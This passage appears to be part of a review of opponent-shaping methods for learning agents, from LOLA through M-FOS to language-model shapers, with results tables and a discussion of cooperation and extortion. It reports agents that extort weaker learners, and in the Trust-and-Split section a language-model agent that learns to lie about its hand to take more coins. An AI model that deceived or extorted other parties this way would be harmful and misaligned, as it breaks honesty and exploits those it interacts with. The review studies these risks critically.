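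where u²ₜ is the opponent's move in situation sₜ. Because the opponent keeps learning, the agent refits the model continually to the most recent games.

Foerster and colleagues tested this in the Coin Game, which Lerer and Peysakhovich had devised. A red agent and a blue agent move around a small grid that holds one coin at a time, either red or blue. An agent scores 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. An agent that leaves such a coin alone gives up 1 point and saves the other 2, the same trade-off as cooperating in the matrix game. Here, though, cooperation takes a series of moves, and each policy is a neural network with a memory of earlier moves.

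Over ten training runs, naive learners picked up coins of both colours indiscriminately. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters picked up their own colour about 80% of the time. The share was about 60% for LOLA agents that had to model their opponents, and their learning was less stable. The gap in joint score is proportionally larger. If a fraction s of the coins go to the agent of the same colour, each coin adds an average of 2s − 1 points to the joint score, out of a possible 1. That is 0 for indiscriminate collecting, about 0.2 with opponent modelling and about 0.6 with access to parameters.

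Foerster and colleagues blamed noise in the opponent models. An agent cannot recover a neural network's exact parameters from its behaviour, because many different parameter settings produce the same moves.

The Coin Game results have not held up well. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues report in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) that bugs in the original code make the results irreproducible. One bug always favoured the red agent when both agents reached a coin together. In a corrected version of the game, LOLA agents using DiCE soon learned to defect, and their training then became highly unstable. Zhao and colleagues also used shorter games and a different kind of network, so their test does not establish that the bugs caused the cooperation seen in 2018. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) left LOLA with DiCE out of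 its Coin Game comparison, citing work by Yu and colleagues in which the method achieved no significant results even with a simplified shared reward.

LOLA was also erratic in a game where agents can respond to how similar their opponent is to themselves. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), one run ended in fairly good cooperation, while four others with the same settings but different random seeds failed.

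### Does it pay to use LOLA?

Foerster and colleagues also asked whether a self-interested player would choose LOLA, and whether a more sophisticated learner could exploit it. In the prisoner's dilemma with exact gradients, they paired naive learners, LOLA agents and second-order LOLA agents, which assume that their opponent uses LOLA. The table gives the return of the agent named on the left.

| Own learning rule | Against naive | Against LOLA | Against second-order LOLA |
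|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.46 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.14 |
| Second-order LOLA | −1.46 | −1.17 | not reported |

A player does better with LOLA than with naive learning against every opponent in the table. Switching to LOLA raises its return from −1.99 to −1.28 against a naive learner, and from −1.54 to −1.04 against a LOLA learner. So if both players start as naive learners, each has a reason to switch, and both are better off when they do.

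When a LOLA agent plays a naive learner, the LOLA agent earns −1.28 and the naive learner earns −1.54. By the payoff formula, these returns correspond to cooperation rates of about 55% for the LOLA agent and 63% for the naive learner. The LOLA agent makes its opponent more cooperative and then cooperates somewhat less itself. The naive learner still earns more than the −1.99 it would have earned against another naive learner. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) reports very similar returns for this pairing, −1.30 and −1.52.

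Against a LOLA agent, second-order LOLA earned −1.17, less than the −1.04 that ordinary LOLA earned, even though it correctly assumed that its opponent was a LOLA agent. Foerster and colleagues took this as a sign that learners would not enter an arms race of ever higher orders.

This is a narrow test of safety. All three rules follow local gradients and look only a short way ahead, and the table covers one game and one step size, 0.5, without error ranges. Foerster and colleagues acknowledged that they had not proved LOLA dominant among gradient-based rules, and they named global search as a possible threat. Since LOLA itself exploits naive learners, they wrote, "there should be means of exploiting LOLA learners in turn", unless LOLA is an equilibrium among learning rules. It is not an equilibrium, because M-FOS, the method introduced in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, later held a LOLA agent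 to −2.09 while earning −0.73 itself.

### The same behaviour in different parameters

Zhao and colleagues found a more basic weakness. LOLA's result depends on how an agent's parameters represent its policy, even when the policies behave identically.

The cause is the gradient step. Suppose an agent's log-odds of cooperating equal kφ, where φ is the number it stores and adjusts. The gradient with respect to φ is k times the gradient with respect to the log-odds, and each unit of change in φ moves the log-odds by k. One step therefore moves the log-odds k² times as far as it would if the agent stored them directly. If the opponent's parameters have this form, doubling k changes its predicted step as much as quadrupling the look-ahead rate would. The look-ahead rate can determine whether LOLA agents cooperate or defect. In a neural network, the scale varies between parameters and changes during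 training.

To demonstrate the problem, Zhao and colleagues gave two networks of the same design different weights that produced the same policy. After a single LOLA update, the two policies differed widely.

Their remedy, proximal LOLA or POLA, limits how far an agent's behaviour may change in one update instead of how far its parameters may move. Agent 1 chooses its new parameters by solving

θ¹_new = argmax over θ of [ V¹(θ, θ²_new(θ)) − β D(π_θ¹, π_θ) ]

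The term D measures how much the probabilities of the agent's moves would change, averaged over situations, and β sets how heavily that change is penalized. Agent 1 predicts the opponent's response, θ²_new(θ), by solving a problem of the same form for the opponent. These problems depend only on behaviour. Zhao and colleagues proved that if each problem has a single best solution, two agents that behave alike before the update will behave alike after it. Replacing the returns with linear approximations and D with the squared distance between old and new parameters gives LOLA.

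Agents can rarely solve these problems exactly. For small games, Zhao and colleagues used an approximation called outer POLA. The agent assumes its opponent will take an ordinary gradient step and improves its own penalised objective in many small steps until it stops changing.

They compared outer POLA with LOLA in the memory-one prisoner's dilemma, with 20 runs per setting and three ways of storing a policy: a plain table of log-odds, a neural network, and a "mixed" table in which one of the parameters also entered the log-odds for every other situation. Agents using the mixed table could still express any policy. The next table gives the average probability of cooperating at the end of training, for payoffs equivalent to those of the 2018 paper. As before, the first letter is the agent's own last move.

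| Learning rule and encoding | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, plain table | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, neural network | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| LOLA, mixed table | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| POLA, plain table | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| POLA, neural network | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
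| POLA, mixed table | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.18 |

With a plain table, LOLA agents learned perfect tit-for-tat in every run, a better result than in 2018. Zhao and colleagues had tuned the learning rates and left out the Taylor expansion, and they found LOLA more consistent without it. With neural networks, agents trained by the same rule often learned to defect unconditionally. With the mixed table, they never learned tit-for-tat and cooperated almost exclusively after the other player had exploited them.

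Neural-network LOLA cooperated more as the benefit-to-cost ratio of cooperation increased. Its probability of cooperating after mutual cooperation was 0.06 at a ratio of 1.67, 0.41 at the original ratio of 2, 0.88 at 2.33 and 0.97 at 4. For neural-network POLA, this probability was at least 0.99 at all four ratios.

Zhao and colleagues counted a run as finding tit-for-tat if the pair earned more than 80% of the best joint reward and both agents cooperated with probability below 0.65 after the other had defected. By this lenient standard, POLA succeeded with both the plain table and the neural network, and it kept most of its success with the mixed table. The neural-network agents still cooperated with probability 0.45 after being exploited, but their average policy satisfies the two limits on forgiveness that a cooperative equilibrium requires in the undiscounted game. Lee and colleagues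 reproduced the comparison in 2026.

In 2022, Zhao and colleagues found similar results with larger policies, using networks that could use the whole history of the game. They estimated gradients from sampled play and ran each method ten times. In the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA pairs sometimes learned to reciprocate but often defected throughout, while POLA pairs almost always cooperated. In the corrected Coin Game, POLA pairs came close to the highest cooperative score. In both games, POLA agents defected against a fixed opponent that always defected, so their cooperation was conditional. Careless tuning of LOLA is unlikely to explain the difference, because Zhao and colleagues tried seven other look-ahead rates for LOLA in each game and did not tune POLA extensively in the prisoner's dilemma.

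POLA agents also reciprocated when they had to model their opponents, though they cooperated slightly less in the Coin Game. Modeling opponents required a lot of data, as the agents played 200 batches of 2,000 games between one set of POLA updates and the next just to keep their models current. They also needed a simulator with the game's exact rules to try out each update before making it.

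## Later methods: extortion, mutual shaping and language-model agents

LOLA looks one learning step ahead, and so does COLA. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* introduced a method, M-FOS, that plans across 100 of the opponent's learning steps. It treats each episode, a complete run of the repeated game, as one move in a larger game, and the opponent learns between episodes. In the larger game, the agent sees the policies that both players have just used and picks its policy for the next episode. Its reward is the return from that episode. It therefore tries to maximise

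Σₜ V¹(θ¹ₜ, θ²ₜ), with θ¹ₜ₊₁ = μ(θ¹ₜ, θ²ₜ) and θ²ₜ₊₁ = f(θ¹ₜ, θ²ₜ)

where t now counts episodes and f is the opponent's learning rule. The agent's own rule for choosing policies, μ, is a neural network trained in advance over many simulated encounters. A LOLA agent has to know f and differentiate it. An M-FOS agent finds out by trial and error what f does, so it needs no second derivatives and no access to the opponent's payoffs. In matrix games it still reads the opponent's policy.

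### Extortion

Against a naive learner in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS agents averaged −0.51. The learner averaged −2.14, which was worse than the −2 it could have secured by defecting throughout. The M-FOS agents played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated often enough, then alternated between a less generous policy and outright defection. The learner took one gradient step per episode and always lagged behind these changes.

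The less generous policy resembles one that Press and Dyson described in 2012. Suppose an agent never cooperates after a defection and cooperates with probability r after a cooperative move. If its opponent cooperates in a fraction x of a long game, the agent cooperates in a fraction rx, and the payoff formula gives

agent's payoff = −2 + (2 − r)x

opponent's payoff = −2 + (2r − 1)x

With r = 1 this is tit-for-tat, and both players gain equally from the opponent's cooperation. With r = 0.8 the agent gains twice as much as the opponent, whatever the opponent does. This is extortion, because the opponent still does best by cooperating in every round, which gives it a return of −1.4 and the agent −0.8. As r falls towards one half, the opponent's gain shrinks to zero and the agent's return approaches −0.5.

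A learner that ends up below −2 does worse than a victim of extortion in this sense, because it is making mistakes. The M-FOS paper therefore tested a stronger opponent, which saw M-FOS's next policy in advance and took a thousand gradient steps to find the best reply. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, and the two players' payoffs lay close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS, as expected under extortion.

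M-FOS's win over LOLA, −0.73 to −2.09, is less secure because it came when a genetic algorithm, which mutates and selects networks, trained μ. When a standard policy-gradient method trained μ instead, the two agents scored about the same, −1.03 and −1.02. In Chicken, LOLA exploited an M-FOS agent that started from a random policy. LOLA usually drove straight after one update, and M-FOS gave way, scoring −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. When M-FOS could also choose its opening policy, it scored 0.5 and LOLA scored −1.5.

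Two M-FOS agents cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, averaging −1.01 each with policies close to tit-for-tat. They had trained first against naive learners, which the designers gradually replaced with other M-FOS agents. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, M-FOS extorted weaker learners when it maximised only its own reward, but led every opponent tested to full mutual cooperation when its reward was the average of all players' rewards.

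### How mutual extortion can lead to cooperation

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) argue that extortion of weak learners and cooperation between strong ones have the same cause. They trained memory-one agents with exact gradients, using 32 runs per setting. Some agents were naive learners, while others were "learning-aware", meaning that, like M-FOS agents, they optimised their returns over many updates by a naive opponent.

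Learning-aware agents learned to extort naive learners, even when they started from unconditional defection. When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, both became cooperative. The payoff formulas above suggest that this happens because an extortioner with r above one half makes cooperation profitable for any opponent, including another extortioner, so each has a reason to cooperate more than before.

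Populations that mixed naive learners with learning-aware agents learned to cooperate. The naive learners gave the learning-aware agents a reason to switch from defection to extortion, and extortion by other learning-aware agents then pushed them to cooperate. Populations of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection, because no agent could watch another learn and discover that its own behaviour influenced that learning.

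Meulemans and colleagues also offer an explanation for why LOLA agents cooperate without any naive learners around them. A LOLA agent models its opponent as a naive learner, which gives it an incentive to extort. But the modeled learner starts from the real opponent's current policy, and the real opponent has the same incentive. If the agent looks only a few steps ahead, the modeled learner stays close to that policy, so the agent is influenced both by its own incentive to extort and by the opponent's extortion. If it looks many steps ahead, the modeled learner moves away from that policy and only the incentive to extort remains.

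Experiments with 64 runs per setting confirmed this. Pairs of LOLA agents cooperated when they used few look-ahead steps but earned little when they used many. A new naive learner trained against a frozen policy from the 20-step version ended up cooperating on unfair terms, so the LOLA agents had not simply learned to defect. Returns improved when Meulemans and colleagues added an extra naive gradient, which is the first term in the 2018 update. Since a very low look-ahead rate also leads to defection, LOLA's cooperation seems to need a moderate amount of look-ahead.

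For larger policies they derived a new learning rule, COALA-PG, which needs neither the opponent's parameters nor second derivatives. It accounts for real learners updating on batches of games, where a single move barely shifts the opponent's next policy. A rule has to add up these small effects or it loses the shaping signal. Recurrent networks trained with COALA-PG cooperated with each other in a mixed population that included naive learners, but defected without the naive learners. The same networks trained with the M-FOS update defected even in the mixed population. These results come from five runs. Lee and colleagues, who had no released code to work from, reproduced the extortion of naive learners but not the cooperation in the mixed population.

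### Learning within a single game

In the mixed population, a designer still has to decide which agents learn quickly and which learn slowly. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, removed that division by using sequence models, networks that read the whole history of a game before each move. Such a network can adapt to an opponent during a game without changing its parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. The same agent therefore learns quickly within a game and slowly across games.

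Each agent played half of its 100-round games against another learning agent and half against a memory-one player with randomly drawn probabilities, without being told which kind it was facing. Across ten runs, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other under both a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and a new one that plans with a learned model of the game. The random players are unlikely to have taught them this directly, because with the payoffs in the LOLA paper, only about one in eight random reactive players rewards cooperation at all.

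Weis and colleagues then tested two variations in which agents did not need to work out who their opponent was. In one, they told each agent at the start what kind of opponent it faced. In the other, they removed the random players. Both variations ended in mutual defection. The second comparison is less clean because it also removed the preliminary training on games between random players that one of the algorithms normally received.

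They also tested the proposed mechanism step by step. An agent trained only against random players learned to identify its opponent and settle on the best reply within a game. A new agent, trained against a frozen copy of the first, learned to extort it. Two of these extortioners, trained against each other, came to cooperate. This is good evidence that the mechanism can work, though it comes from one game with small networks. It isn't independent support for the theory, since Meulemans and João Sacramento worked on both papers.

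### A learned update rule and a tournament

DUOS, a learned update rule from Lee and colleagues, got a naive learner to cooperate 92.9% of the time without access to the learner's parameters or payoffs. DUOS itself ended up cooperating in only 16.4% of rounds.

Two DUOS agents cooperated in 93.4% of rounds, rising to 99.8% in the final ones. But whenever DUOS trained against a copy of itself, Lee and colleagues rewarded each agent with the average of their two returns. Because the agents shared a reward, this second apparent case of exploiters cooperating with their equals is weak evidence that purely selfish shapers would cooperate.

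Their tournament lets readers directly compare how different methods treat a naive learner. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player scores 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. LOLA and POLA had to infer the opponent's policy from its moves. SHAPER, a descendant of M-FOS, uses a single recurrent network.

| Method | Its average reward | Naive learner's average reward |
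|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 3.96 | 0.90 |
| M-FOS | 3.88 | 1.08 |
| POLA | 3.75 | 1.26 |
| SHAPER | 3.53 | 1.57 |
| LOLA | 2.90 | 2.60 |

LOLA was the only one of the five that brought the learner close to the rewards of mutual cooperation. The others earned far more for themselves, but they did badly against one another. For example, M-FOS earned 1.42 and SHAPER 1.35 when they played each other.

DUOS averaged 0.849 over four matrix games, with each game's scores rescaled so that the best method gets 1 and the worst 0. LOLA came second with 0.642, about level with SHAPER at 0.641 and ahead of M-FOS at 0.557. LOLA was therefore competitive with later methods that have much longer horizons, although LOLA used both players' payoffs and DUOS used only its own. In the Coin Game, DUOS did no shaping, and its rule reduced to ordinary reinforcement learning.

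The ranking omits two newer methods because they failed the reproduction checks that Lee and colleagues had set in advance. LOQA, which shapes an opponent using estimates of the values the opponent assigns to its actions, passed in one of three runs with its published settings and in none with its released code. Advantage Alignment failed in all six runs.

### Language-model agents

LOLA's derivatives require too much computation for language models, so researchers have adapted the two alternatives, long-horizon training and a formula that needs less computation. ShapeLLM, the method in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, uses long-horizon training. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and each chose its move by producing a single token. The opponent updated after every 20-round episode, while the shaper updated only after five episodes and had a running count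 of each outcome in its prompt. The baseline was two naive learners. Each trained pair then played 100 games, and the table gives average rewards per round over five training runs (ten for the baselines in the table's last three games).

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
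| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper prefers mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In Stag Hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but hunting a hare alone is safer. Shaping helped both players in this game because their interests coincided. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, it hurt the opponent badly, although the opponent could have guaranteed itself 1 per round by always defecting. In a control experiment, giving a naive learner a summary of the current episode did not produce the effect, so extra information alone doesn't explain it.

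*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* takes the second route, with Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for a player than that player's average in the same situation. Ordinary policy-gradient learning reinforces actions in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A¹. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

A¹ₜ + βγ A²ₜ Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ γ^(t−k) A¹ₖ

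where A² is the other player's advantage and β sets the strength of shaping. The sum measures how well the agent has done recently. If it has done well, the extra term reinforces actions that help the other player. If it has done badly, the term reinforces actions that hurt the other player. The rule therefore pushes towards reciprocity with first derivatives only. The derivation assumes that the opponent favours actions in proportion to the exponential of their estimated value, and training requires access to the other player's advantages. The finished agent needs no such access.

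The researchers first confirmed that naive reinforcement learning makes language models greedy. Models from several families began training with higher rewards in the prisoner's dilemma than greedy play would earn, but lost this advantage as training went on, even though the prompt called the moves A and B and never named the game. The researchers then trained Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B with Advantage Alignment in eight runs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with each other and with unconditional cooperators, and defected against defectors. In a three-run test, the average reward was 2.96 with Advantage Alignment's extra term and 1.0 without it.

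The most demanding game was Trust-and-Split, in which two players exchange messages and then divide ten coins. Each round, the coins are worth ten times as much to one player as to the other, and neither knows at first whose value is higher. The baseline agents were trained either on their own reward or on the sum of both players' rewards.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward v. own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
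| Summed reward v. summed reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed reward v. own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment v. itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment v. own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment v. summed reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Training with a shared reward gave the best result with cooperative partners and the worst against a selfish player. Advantage Alignment achieved smaller joint gains in exchange for protection against exploitation, and it slightly exploited unconditional cooperators. A new selfish agent learned to cooperate when it trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent. When the opponent was a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, the selfish agent learned to lie about whose hand was higher and to take more of the coins.

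Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs still ended with greedy agents, and all three runs with another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down into malformed output. Several of the researchers had also invented the method, so no independent group has yet answered the failed reproduction by Lee and colleagues. Both studies used two-player games, and ShapeLLM's players could not talk to each other. The models, from 2024, had 2 and 7 billion parameters and were far weaker than the agents that companies deploy in 2026.

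Outside language models, *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applied Advantage Alignment to a simulated economy of companies and investors facing climate risk. The Advantage Alignment agents ended with more total wealth than ordinary learners. The researchers had to multiply the effectiveness of spending on climate mitigation by 70 to make the simulation a social dilemma.

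### A route to reciprocity or a model of manipulation

Cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems with different goals can work together, needs methods that don't depend on a common objective. Hammond, Chan and colleagues point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that aligning each system with its own user will not prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge. One of their recommendations is to scale up "peer incentivisation" to the most advanced models, so that these models learn to influence one another's incentives. LOLA is an early example of how this could lead selfish agents to reciprocate.

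Hammond and colleagues also list coercion and extortion among the forms that conflict between AI systems could take, and shaping can produce both. A fair test is whether the shaped learner ends up better off than it would have been without the shaper. LOLA passed in the 2018 prisoner's dilemma test, where naive learners did better against it than against each other. M-FOS fails, since its opponent earned −2.14 instead of −1.98, and ShapeLLM fails badly, since its opponent earned 0.10 instead of 1.00. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation article, extortion can count as prosocial because it induces cooperation. That defence applies to a victim who responds well and gains a little, but not to learners whom a shaper keeps below what they could have secured alone.

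Later evidence casts doubt on the same article's suggestion that a world full of M-FOS agents would be "maximally pro-social" because they cooperate with each other. Besides the defection that Meulemans and colleagues found with sequence models, only one of three M-FOS self-play runs passed when Lee and colleagues checked the original code in the Coin Game. According to the article, relying on such agents for protection also has a drawback, because people with less computing power will be easier to exploit if the defence against extortion is a more sophisticated learner.

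Giving shapers a prosocial objective avoids this race, but someone has to impose it, and the choice of objective affects the outcome. The ShapeLLM researchers considered rewarding their shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs and found that this moved the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and the opponent defects. The other remedies in the Foundation's article rely on the victims, who could learn to recognise extortion and then refuse to play, report it to a trusted authority, or accept a loss to punish it, as some people do in experiments. None of the learners that M-FOS extorted did any of these.
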